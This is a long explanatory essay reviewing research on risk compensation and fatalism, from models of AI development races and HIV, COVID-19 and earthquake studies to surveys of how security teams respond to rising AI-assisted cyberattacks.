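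Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between two rival states to use a powerful new technology, such as military AI. In each round, a state can use the technology or wait. Waiting gives it time to learn how to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that has learned more can choose a weaker version that it understands better.

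In one of their examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait. If the state that is behind catches up, they use a weaker version with a 5% chance of disaster. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4%.

Suppose that safety research cuts the risk of each use from 25% to 15%. Both states now consider the powerful version worth the risk, so neither is willing to wait any longer, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16%. Cutting the risk of each use to 6% would lower the overall chance to about 6%, which is still higher than before the research began.

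This happens only if the rivals were holding back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them but too small to make the technology safe. If they would use the most powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the danger. Rivals are more likely to do so when they are bitter enemies, for whom losing is almost as bad as a disaster. In this model, reducing the hostility between rivals never increases the risk and often lowers it.

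Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies a related model, by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues, to competing AI companies. It shows how companies could cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough by building more capable and riskier systems. But it calls a net increase in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because that requires quite restrictive assumptions. A more realistic worry is that safety research achieves less than researchers hoped.

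*Notes on risk compensation* shows that even a developer with no rivals might compensate for safety work by building a more capable AI system. In the simplest model, the developer chooses the system's capability, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), and the value of avoiding one is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if *S* is below *k*.

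If *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If safety work doubles to 4, the developer chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%. But if the developer can't use more capability than 3, further safety work raises the chance, which reaches 90% when *S* is 30. Aviation is an example of both effects. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early improvements probably led to more crashes by making flying popular. Once planes were in wide use, pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly, and further improvements saved lives.

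A commenter on the essay objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety research could not make them much less cautious. The essay's author broadly agreed, but thought this could change as AI became more powerful and dangerous. Anthropic's decision against a wide release of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this has begun to change. A company that withholds a model because of its dangers may release it once the safeguards look good enough, but the public is safer only if they really are good enough.

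### What falling caution would mean

Risk homeostasis is hard to reconcile with the view that the growing threat from AI is making defenders fatalistic. If AI doubles a team's chance of a breach and the team's target level of risk stays the same, the theory predicts that the team will work harder until the risk feels acceptable again. If the team becomes less careful instead, then its target has risen, it has not noticed the danger, or the theory does not describe it.

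A company's target level of risk can rise without anyone losing hope. A company that fears losing customers to a faster competitor has more to gain from taking chances, so it may knowingly accept more risk. If security chiefs say in a survey that AI tools have made them more willing to accept cyber risk, the tools' usefulness might fully explain the change. By contrast, a team that has not noticed the danger is more like NASA's managers, who thought the damaged seals were safe.

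Fatalism is the case that the theory explains least well, because the theory assumes that people can change how much risk they face. Wilde's drivers can always make themselves safer by slowing down, but fatalistic defenders do not believe they have a comparable option. They may know that the risk is far above what they would like and still do nothing, because they expect that more effort would not reduce it.

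Researchers could separate these explanations by regularly asking security teams how likely a breach is in the next year, what chance of a breach they would accept, and how much another month of repairs would lower the chance of a breach. If a team's target level of risk has risen, the chance it would accept should go up. A team that has missed the danger should give an estimate well below what the incident data suggest. A fatalistic team should say that another month of repairs would make almost no difference. The question about acceptable risk needs careful wording because people who have given up may say they accept a risk when they only feel stuck with it.

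## Experiments on whether believing harm is unavoidable reduces precautions

To find out whether fatalism changes behavior, researchers have to alter what people believe about a danger and then see what they do. Experiments have done this with HIV, COVID-19 and earthquakes, but hardly any have done it with cybersecurity.

### How more danger can justify less care

Rational fatalism means cutting precautions because, given what one believes about a risk, one more precaution would barely lower the chance of harm. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, works this out for HIV. Suppose each exposure to a virus has a chance *x* of infecting someone who has already had ten exposures and has not taken a test since. One more exposure makes a difference only if the first ten did no harm, so it raises the chance of infection by

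*x*(1 − *x*)^10.

| Believed risk of each exposure | Chance that ten exposures have already caused infection | Extra risk from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.5 percentage points |
| 30% | 97% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 percentage points |

People have more reason to be careful as the infection risk they perceive rises from 1% to 10%. But someone who believes the risk is 30% should conclude that they are almost certainly infected already, so they have slightly less to lose from another exposure than someone who believes it is 1%.

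Kerwin's full model also counts future exposures that people cannot avoid, for example because a condom breaks. If *m* is the number of unavoidable exposures, past and future, a person chooses the number of further exposures *y* that makes this as large as possible:

*B*(*y*) − *c*[1 − (1 − *x*)^(*y* + *m*)]

*B* is the benefit of the further exposures and *c* is the cost of being infected. Fatalism sets in at a lower risk when there are more exposures in total. Kerwin puts that threshold at 63% for a single exposure and 22% for four.

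The argument depends on harm that can happen only once and cannot be undone, and most breaches are not like that. Suppose a company has eleven unrepaired servers, each with a 50% chance of a break-in this year. Repairing one lowers the expected number of break-ins from 5.5 to 5, even though it lowers the chance of at least one break-in only from 99.95% to 99.90%. If each break-in costs $200,000, the repair saves $100,000 on average.

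Counting only whether *any* break-in happens also makes the last repair look far more valuable than the first. Once the company has repaired ten of the servers, repairing the last one removes the whole remaining 50% chance of a break-in, which is about a thousand times the reduction from the first repair. Managers who judged repairs one at a time in this way might never start, because the first repair would seem to achieve almost nothing.

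### What happened when people in Malawi heard that HIV was less infectious

In 2012, Kerwin tested the theory in 70 villages in southern Malawi. Interviewers asked 1,503 sexually active adults about their beliefs and their sex lives. In half of the villages, chosen at random, they also told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 per act. The median participant had overestimated the risk per act nearly a thousandfold. A school textbook may have contributed, since its only example was a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

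One to four months later, the interviewers found 1,292 of these people again. On average, those who had heard the good news were having about 11% more sex, as expected if lower risk simply makes people less careful. But among the tenth of participants whose initial estimates of the risk were highest, the news reduced sexual activity by about 49%. Before statistical adjustment, people in this group who had heard the news reported having sex 0.9 times in the past week, compared with 2.6 times for those who had not. Learning that HIV was less infectious seems to have persuaded them that it was still worth trying to avoid.

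Two further results fit the theory. Among the most fearful people, those who had been more sexually active, and so had more past exposures to worry about, cut back much more. The most fearful people also became about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test, which makes sense if they had stopped assuming they knew what the result would be.

This is the best evidence that rational fatalism affects what people do, but the fatalistic group contained only 112 people. Kerwin could randomly assign the information but not people's initial beliefs, and the most fearful people were also older and had been sexually active for longer. The result held after adjustments for these and many other differences, but it depends on people reporting their sex lives accurately.

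The pattern was also more abrupt than the formula predicts. People who understood the arithmetic would have become fatalistic gradually and at much lower levels of risk. These participants became fatalistic only when they thought a single sex act with a random partner was more than about 80% likely to infect them. Kerwin suggests they were using a rule of thumb that a person is either safe or doomed. An earlier version of the paper, Kerwin (2018), reported that fatalism was more pronounced among people who thought they might already have HIV, but in the 2022 version the difference between them and other participants was too small to rule out chance.

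Other experiments in Malawi show how easily this effect can be missed or misread. In *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, people lowered their estimates of deaths from AIDS as others in their community learned their test results, and then used condoms less, which is ordinary risk compensation. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, adults aged 45 and over learned about their chances of survival, which people in poor countries often underestimate. A year later they were taking fewer sexual risks. The main cause was that they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which would make potential partners more likely to be infected, though the result could be mistaken for a decline in fatalism.

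### Telling people that COVID-19 was unstoppable

Early in the pandemic, many people thought they would catch COVID-19 whatever they did. Kerwin cites an experiment in which Jesper Akesson and colleagues surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and Britain in late March 2020. They told some participants that each infected person would typically infect two others, and told the rest that the number was five. Both figures came from real studies. Participants initially believed, on average, that the number was 28.

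Afterward, the group that had heard "two" believed on average that a carrier would infect 21 people, and the group that had heard "five" believed 26. For each additional person they thought a carrier would infect, participants were about half a percentage point less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk, so the five-person gap between the groups corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. The effect on handwashing was smaller and less certain, and there was no clear effect on working from home.

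Akesson and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance of catching the virus while keeping away from others, and *q* the chance of catching it from friends. Seeing friends adds *q*(1 − *p*) to the total risk. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 30%, seeing friends adds 24 percentage points. If a more infectious virus raises *p* to 70% and *q* to 60%, seeing friends adds only 18 points. A company might reason the same way about its own unpatched servers if it expected attackers to get in through a supplier anyway.

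The participants said what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The experiment did not find Kerwin's pattern, in which only people with extreme beliefs are fatalistic, but it had too few participants in each subgroup to test this well.

*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) reports an experiment with a message closer to "when, not if." On March 27, 2020, Hayes and Clerk randomly assigned Americans to read an opinion piece arguing that the virus was unstoppable, one arguing that social distancing worked, or nothing. They analyzed data from 851 people.

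| Message | Fatalism, compared with no message | Support for precautions, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| The virus is unstoppable | Rose by 0.17 standard deviations | No change |
| Distancing works | Fell by 0.22 standard deviations | Rose by 0.21 standard deviations |

The gloomy article made people more fatalistic but did not measurably reduce their willingness to take precautions. This counts against the claim that the slogan "when, not if" must do harm, but it is not strong evidence that the slogan is harmless. People who were more fatalistic supported precautions much less, with a correlation of −0.78. If fatalism caused all of that difference, the article's effect on fatalism, a rise of 0.17 standard deviations, should reduce support by about 0.13 standard deviations. With fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall that small. Participants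 also read the article only once, whereas security staff may hear the slogan for years.

Hayes and Clerk also found that more fatalistic people were more depressed but less afraid and less insecure. If fatalism relieves fear, some people may hold on to it for that reason, even when they have evidence that precautions work.

### Whether frightening messages backfire

Vendors and security chiefs often try to frighten people into action. Psychologists call messages meant to do this fear appeals, and have argued for decades about whether they backfire. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is an influential theory of when they do. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes it. People who see a serious threat consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out, two beliefs that together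 make up perceived efficacy. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

Suppose a manager at a small firm reads about a ransomware attack on a similar company. A manager who trusts the firm's backups and knows how to test them will probably schedule a test, but one who has no idea whether the backups work may decide that criminals would not bother with a firm that size.

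Witte's model and rational fatalism both predict that a frightening message can reduce precautions. A rational fatalist still thinks the risk is high, but in Witte's model, someone controlling their fear may come to think it is low. Researchers who ask security teams how likely a breach is could therefore mistake frightened people for complacent ones.

Three reviews of earlier experiments disagree about how serious the problem is. Witte and Allen concluded in 2000 that fear appeals work, but only alongside messages about efficacy. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behavior. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, including Peters and Kok, concluded that the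 experimental evidence weighs against using threatening health information.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better with statements about efficacy, but the paper found no circumstances in which they backfired, even without those statements.

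In some experiments, frightening messages do appear to have backfired. In one on bulimia, a frightening message worsened behavior by 0.60 standard deviations without efficacy statements and improved it by 1.40 with them. But each comparison had only 22 people, and other small experiments found no such difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments the researchers counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many that measured only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a fear appeal made no difference. Peters and colleagues asked a question closer to the one that matters for security, but they had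 only six experiments, which is too few to settle it.

Even the reassuring result does not show that the slogan "when, not if" is harmless. A fear appeal warns people that they will be harmed unless they follow some advice, so it always implies that the harm is avoidable. The slogan includes no such condition. But a security chief who tells the board that a breach is certain, then asks for money to limit the damage, does imply that some of the harm is avoidable.

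### Why some buildings stayed up

Earthquakes are a useful comparison because nobody can prevent them, but people can prevent much of the damage. Devès, in *Seismic risk*, quotes the basic distinction between blaming the damage on the size of the earthquake, which nobody can control, and blaming it on the design of the buildings, which can be changed.

The psychologist John McClure and colleagues tested whether news reports could move people from one explanation to the other. In their early experiments, described in NZSM Online, people thought damage was more preventable when they read that it had affected particular buildings than when it seemed to have affected everything. *The effects of media descriptions on judgements about earthquakes*, a study of 160 students, found that reports of selective damage led readers to blame building design.

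In *The effects of news media reports on earthquake attributions and preventability judgments*, McClure and Velluppillai (2013) repeated the test with a disaster their participants knew well, the deadly February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. They gave each of 75 people in Wellington one of two articles made up of real newspaper extracts. One described a city in ruins and quoted a builder who said that with such ground movement "there's nothing you can do". The other explained that most new buildings had withstood the earthquake well and many old ones had not.

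| Judgment | After the article about ruins | After the article comparing buildings |
|---|---|---|
| How preventable the damage was (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| How well poor building design explained the damage (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| How well the earthquake's power explained it (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Share of the city's buildings badly damaged | 52% | 53% |

Readers of the two articles agreed about how powerful the earthquake was and how much it had destroyed, but disagreed about whether anyone could have limited the damage. So an article can make people less fatalistic about a particular disaster without playing down the danger.

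The article did not change fatalism in general, though. Both groups were about equally likely to agree with statements such as "nothing is going to help if there were an earthquake", and an earlier study by McClure's group had found the same. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone later took precautions, such as securing a bookcase. Fatalistic people tend to be less prepared for earthquakes, but that might be because preparing makes people less fatalistic.

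Living near a real earthquake did not seem to make people give up on preparing. *Are two earthquakes better than one* compared three New Zealand cities after earthquakes in Canterbury and Cook Strait. People in Christchurch and Wellington, the cities close to the earthquakes, prepared more than people in Palmerston North, and people in Christchurch were among the least fatalistic. The cities differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

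After a large attack, security teams could follow the example of the Christchurch article. Suppose criminals exploit the same flaw at 50 companies and steal customer data from 12. Of those 12, 10 had let the affected server connect to everything else. The usual headline would be that hackers hit 50 companies. A report comparing the 12 with the other 38 would be just as frank about the attack and much more useful to someone deciding what to repair.

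### The missing security experiment

Security researchers have borrowed the theory of fear appeals, but their experiments have mostly varied how frightening a warning is. *When information security depends on font size* varied how threatening and how prominent a warning was across five groups totaling about 1,500 people. The most threatening and prominent version produced slightly more fear and slightly stronger intentions to act than the mildest one, but did not make people feel significantly more vulnerable. The experiment did not test whether believing an attack will succeed anyway changes what people do.

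A better test would give finance and security chiefs one of four versions of the same funding request. Half would read that a breach is inevitable, and half that it is a serious risk. Within each half, some would also see evidence of what the proposed protection had achieved elsewhere. If the word "inevitable" reduced spending only when that evidence was missing, security chiefs could keep saying that breaches are inevitable as long as they also explained what the money would buy. If it reduced spending with or without the evidence, they should stop saying so.

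### What carries over to security teams and budget committees

People in Malawi were making private, unmonitored decisions about their own bodies, whereas a security analyst who has lost hope still has a manager, a list of alerts and a salary as reasons to keep working. Fatalism would therefore probably do more damage to work that nobody demands, such as investigating an odd login that set off no alarm or arguing against yet another exception to the rules.

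Security professionals probably also have more accurate beliefs than Kerwin's villagers, who became fatalistic only when they perceived the risk as extreme. The survey in which 86% of security professionals agreed that breaches are inevitable does not show that they perceive the risk as close to that extreme. Someone can be sure that a breach will happen eventually and still think, correctly, that this month's repairs will prevent one this year.

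Correcting an exaggerated fear can also make some people less careful. In Malawi, learning that the risk was lower than they had believed made the most fearful tenth much more careful and most other people slightly less careful. If a company's staff learned that its yearly chance of a serious breach was 9% rather than 90%, a few might take more precautions while the rest took fewer. Showing staff which repairs stopped which attacks seems safer, because it increases their confidence in the repairs without lowering their estimate of the danger.

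Budget committees are less likely than analysts to be frightened or worn down, but more likely to make the mistake with the eleven servers. They see requests one at a time and may ask whether a purchase will stop the company being breached, which it usually won't. A security chief could instead tell them how many incidents the purchase should prevent and how much smaller it should make the rest. The Gordon-Loeb model also requires this sort of argument.

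Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective when they recommended doing something once than when they recommended doing it repeatedly. A frightening presentation might therefore persuade a committee to buy a new backup system, which takes one vote. It might do little to get staff to test that system or do the weekly work of keeping servers repaired.

Some thefts do resemble an incurable infection, because they can't be undone. An AI company that believes a foreign government has already copied its best model can expect guarding that model to do less good. It would still have reason to guard the model against criminals, and to protect its next model, which nobody has stolen yet.

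## What security teams do with money and attention as AI attacks increase

The experiments on fatalism tested villagers, students and newspaper readers. The evidence on whether organizations that expect breaches do less about them comes mostly from surveys of the people who run security. ManageEngine, which sells IT management and security software, conducted the most relevant survey in July 2026. It questioned 700 IT and security leaders in the United States and Canada who had all experienced a security incident or breach.

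### What leaders believe after a breach

Of these leaders, 33% believed that a major incident was inevitable regardless of their defenses. Another 18% came closest to admitting fatalism, saying that expecting incidents had reduced urgency because incidents now felt unavoidable.

Yet 91% were confident in their organization's security. Since 33% were convinced that a major incident was coming, at least 24% of the leaders must have been both confident and convinced. People who have given up don't usually describe themselves as confident. These leaders may trust their ability to contain an attack, as supporters of "assume breach" would hope, or they may be complacent, as NASA's managers were about the O-rings.

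In a ManageEngine survey, 29% of leaders said security got consistent attention all year. Another 25% said it competed with too many business priorities, 24% said it got attention mainly after incidents, and 22% said their teams were becoming desensitized because incidents were common. The shares add up to 100%, so each leader apparently chose one answer, and some who chose business priorities may also have had desensitized teams. Becoming desensitized is reasonable if most incidents are harmless phishing emails, as they are for many businesses.

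After an incident, heightened attention to security lasted between one and six months for 80% of the leaders, and only 8% said security had become a permanent priority. But a company that spends three months repairing the cause of a breach and then returns to its normal routine may have done what it should. It is more worrying that 44% made no structural or strategic change after the incident.

In the survey, 55% of leaders had become more willing to accept cyber risk since adopting AI. Two thirds always or often acted on an AI system's recommendations without checking them further. This looks more like risk compensation than fatalism, because 81% also said that AI had made decisions easier. Better tools would give leaders little reason to take more risk if they thought their efforts were useless.

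ManageEngine sells products to security leaders, so it has an interest in finding them complacent. The bigger problem is that it surveyed only leaders who had been through a breach. If a third of leaders who hadn't been breached also thought a major incident inevitable, going through one would seem to have had no effect on that belief. If only a tenth did, breaches might make leaders fatalistic, or fatalistic leaders might be breached more often. The survey can show that these attitudes are common among leaders who have been through an incident, but not what caused them or what they led to.

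ManageEngine could use the answers it already has to compare the leaders who called an incident inevitable with the rest. If the first group lost focus sooner and made fewer lasting changes, even among companies of similar size and budget, the case against "when, not if" thinking would be stronger.

### Where the money went

Budgets show priorities better than attitudes do, but they don't show whether teams spent the money well. IANS Research and the recruitment company Artico Search publish a yearly benchmark of security budgets. The 2026 edition draws on more than 500 security executives, according to *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026).

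*AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the average security budget grew by 5%, but the median did not grow. Budgets were flat at 45% of organizations and fell at another 10%. Average growth had been 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, a five-year low, according to *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025). So the typical security team got no extra money in the year that AI models became much better at hacking, and its budget shrank slightly after inflation.

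This fits poorly with risk compensation, which predicts that organizations facing more danger will do more to protect themselves. But it doesn't show that they have lost hope. Of the security chiefs whose budgets had shrunk, 78% cited companywide cost-cutting. A finance chief who privately thought security spending was futile might also call a cut cost-saving, but the pattern across types of organization suggests that money matters more than fatalism. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 1% at government bodies and nonprofits, although people in both groups presumably read the same news about AI attacks.

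Major breaches at other companies in the same industry did not seem to increase security budgets much. Among security chiefs whose budgets had grown, 48% cited greater business or operational risk, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry.

Security chiefs named AI more often than any other priority for new money, with 69% choosing it, though they could choose several. AI still accounted for only 3% of spending in the benchmark, which gave it a separate line for the first time. Security budgets leave out some AI spending, because 38% of organizations pay for AI through their IT, data or innovation budgets.

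Spending on people barely moved. Staff costs fell from 39% to 37% of the average budget, while software rose from 29% to 35%. The new AI line made up half of the software increase. If a $10 million budget followed these averages and grew by 5%, staff costs would stay at about $3.9 million, so the team would have more tools but about the same number of people to run them.

Only 45% of security chiefs received a budget increase in 2026, but 64% expected one the following year. Surveys of expected budgets, such as the PwC survey in which 84% of executives forecast growth, may therefore be too optimistic.

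Other surveys found that money was not keeping up with the work. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), budgets again grew by 5% on average, and 58% of respondents said theirs were too small to deal with the risks from AI. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey of 1,600 security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint. Eight in ten said their employers expected them to manage the risks of AI without a matching increase in resources or expertise.

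The people answering these surveys have an obvious reason to say they need more money. But their complaint is also evidence against fatalism, because someone who believed that security work made no difference would have little reason to ask for more funding.

### What people and firms do after an attack

If attacks make people feel helpless, victims should try less hard afterward, at least when they could do nothing to stop the attack. Jardine, Leverett and Geer, in *Hezah! Ransomware*, tested something close to this with a 2020 survey of just over 2,000 Americans. They asked whether people had suffered a ransomware attack or had their records exposed in a data breach in the past year. They also asked six questions about how much money, time and mental effort people meant to put into security.

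Victims may differ from other people in ways that affect these answers. The ransomware victims, for example, were younger than average and more often male. Jardine and colleagues therefore matched victims with people who reported neither kind of attack but had similar incomes, ages, computer skills and confidence online.

| Experience in the past year | Number of people | Difference in planned security effort, compared with similar people who reported no attack | 95% confidence interval |
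|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware only | 93 | +0.47 standard deviations | +0.29 to +0.66 |
| Data breach only | 494 | +0.06 standard deviations | −0.04 to +0.15 |

Ransomware victims planned to do considerably more, which is the opposite of giving up. People whose records had been exposed planned to do about the same as everyone else. The researchers had predicted this difference because ransomware victims have to pay the ransom, restore their files or lose them, whereas a company whose customer records leak usually bears most of the direct cost of the leak.

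Control might explain the difference just as well, since people can back up their own computers but cannot repair a retailer's database. Even so, people whose records had leaked did not become noticeably less willing to protect themselves. The confidence interval rules out anything more than a very small drop in willingness.

The survey measured intentions, and ransomware victims may not have acted on theirs. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences. For example, someone who already worried about security might be more likely to recognize an attack as ransomware and report it. The participants were individuals dealing mostly with their own devices, so the results may not apply to a company where the security team wants to act but the finance department does not.

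Companies' responses are less consistent. In IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the share of breached organizations that planned to increase security spending was 51% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened risk management after an attack. Neither result suggests that companies are widely giving up on defense, though about half of the breached organizations in IBM's 2025 report planned no increase in spending.

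Money spent in response to a breach may also achieve less than money spent beforehand. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that healthcare organizations that invested before a failure had fewer later failures than those that invested because of one. A manager who waits for a breach before asking for money could therefore get the budget but prevent fewer failures with it.

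The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey avoids ManageEngine's main weakness because it used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, whether or not they had been attacked. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in AI hacking in the year of its release. Senior managers at 72% of businesses treated security as a high priority, about the same share as in earlier years. Among the other measures, some rose and others fell.

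| Measure | 2024/2025 | 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with a board member responsible for security | 27% | 31% |
| Micro businesses (under 10 staff) requiring two-factor login | 35% | 43% |
| Small businesses (10 to 49 staff) that had assessed their security risks | 48% | 41% |
| Small businesses whose plans for staying open covered cyberattacks | 53% | 44% |
| Medium businesses updating senior managers at least once a year | 78% | 70% |
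| Charities treating security as a high priority | 68% | 60% |

The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack did not change between the two years, so a rise in attacks cannot easily explain the declines. Small businesses had improved the year before and mostly fell back to their earlier level. The decline among charities came from those with incomes under £100,000. In interviews, smaller organizations in particular said the economy was squeezing their security budgets, and one small care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers.

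After a breach or attack, 61% of businesses acted to prevent another, most often by training staff or making other changes involving people. The other 39% did not, though some of them had only received phishing emails that did no harm. Helplessness would be most likely among businesses hit repeatedly. Among businesses that suffered any cyber crime, the median number in a year was three but the mean was 19, so a few must have suffered a great many. Comparing those few with businesses hit once would be a good use of DSIT's data.

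### Why attentive people miss attacks

A security analyst can stop noticing attacks while still believing that the work matters, partly because there are so many false alarms. Suppose a very accurate monitoring system checks a million events a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. It flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events. The analysts receive 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so an analyst who assumes that the next alert is false will be right about 99% of the time.

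Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied a similar burden among clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). Each additional computer reminder during a patient's visit reduced the chance that the clinician would accept a reminder by about 30%, and acceptance fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, which suggests that the volume and repetition of alerts mattered more than a gradual loss of concern. If security analysts respond in the same way, removing duplicate alerts would help more than urging analysts to pay attention.

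Attention also declines during long periods of watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. Nobody had told them that missing the signals was inevitable, and the decline came too soon for a loss of morale to explain it.

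Rare attacks are harder to spot than common ones, even at the start of a shift. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. A good spam filter could therefore make a company's employees worse at recognizing the few fraudulent messages that get through, even if they are no more careless than before.

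If AI makes attacks more common, analysts should get better at recognizing each one, but they will also have more alerts to get through. They may catch more attacks in total while missing a larger share, and a manager who looked only at the missed attacks could mistake overload for indifference.

The people who contain attacks are already under strain. *After 26 years in incident response, I'm more concerned about burnout* (2026), by Kirtley, who leads incident response at IBM, cites research in which 68% of responders regularly dealt with at least two attacks at once. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,800 people for the 2026 *State of Cybersecurity* report by ISACA, an international association for security and audit professionals. In that survey, 68% said their jobs had become more stressful over five years, and 52%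 said they faced unrealistic expectations or too much work. Only 35% had seen more attacks than a year earlier, so the number of attacks cannot fully explain the stress.

These surveys did not measure whether stressed analysts missed more attacks. A company could test this by secretly planting harmless simulated attacks at different times of day. If analysts caught most of them at the start of a shift and few at the end, then recovered by the next morning, tiredness would be the likely cause. If they ignored the tests all day, even on quiet days, they might have stopped believing that investigations were worthwhile.

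### Whether fatalism is accurate

Defenders who expect to fail might be right. The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend their systems. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which the NCSC published in November, describes attacks by people using AI agents, which can carry out many steps of an attack without a human directing each one. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several industries.

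The agency also found that attackers were using no new kinds of weakness, and wrote that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They might now find within minutes an exposed password or forgotten connection that once went unnoticed for years. But the tools are noisy, so defenders who are watching can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone builds quieter ones.

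Victims' accounts support this. Only 15% of the leaders in ManageEngine's survey said a sophisticated, targeted attack beyond their defenses had contributed to their most recent incident, while 20% said competing business priorities had. The low figure is more believable because blaming a sophisticated attacker would have been less embarrassing.

If nearly every attack is preventable, it may seem that nearly every *organization* could avoid being breached. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this does not follow. Suppose attackers would break into a company with poor security twice a year on average, and good practice stops 95% of those breaches. The company can then expect 0.1 breaches a year. If AI makes attacks five times as common, it can expect 10 a year with poor security and 0.5 with good practice. Assuming that breaches happen independently, its chance of at least one over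 five years is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 92%.

The company would be right to expect a breach but badly wrong to conclude that its work was useless. Good practice prevented 1.9 breaches a year before attacks increased and 9.5 a year afterward. Fatalism becomes more tempting as attacks increase, but abandoning good practice would also lead to many more additional breaches than before.

The NCSC's evidence covers only attacks that the agency learned about, which may exclude the stealthiest ones. A weakness that looks easy to fix after an attack may also have been one of a thousand waiting to be fixed. Telling an exhausted team that every breach was preventable might only persuade it that failure was its own fault. In the puzzle experiments, that kind of explanation seemed to make depressed people perform worse.

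On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to repair flaws within hours. This advice suggests that the agency thinks defense can still work, but a team that takes a month to repair flaws may not be able to follow it.

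The NCSC puts much of the blame on years of neglect. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that AI lets attackers exploit vulnerabilities that organizations had "tolerated for far too long" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. Organizations that ran old, unrepaired systems for years without harm may have come to see them as safe, as NASA did with damaged seals, or may never have set aside the money to replace them. They could have done either without believing that attacks were unstoppable.

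### Fatalism, or too little money, staff and authority?

ManageEngine asked the leaders it surveyed what prevented lasting improvement after an incident. The most common answer was competing business priorities (25%), followed by budget constraints (23%), security fatigue (20%), staff shortages (17%) and lack of executive support (16%). About four fifths of the answers concerned money, people or the backing of managers. The fifth who blamed security fatigue may have meant that their colleagues were tired of security demands, not that they thought security does not work.

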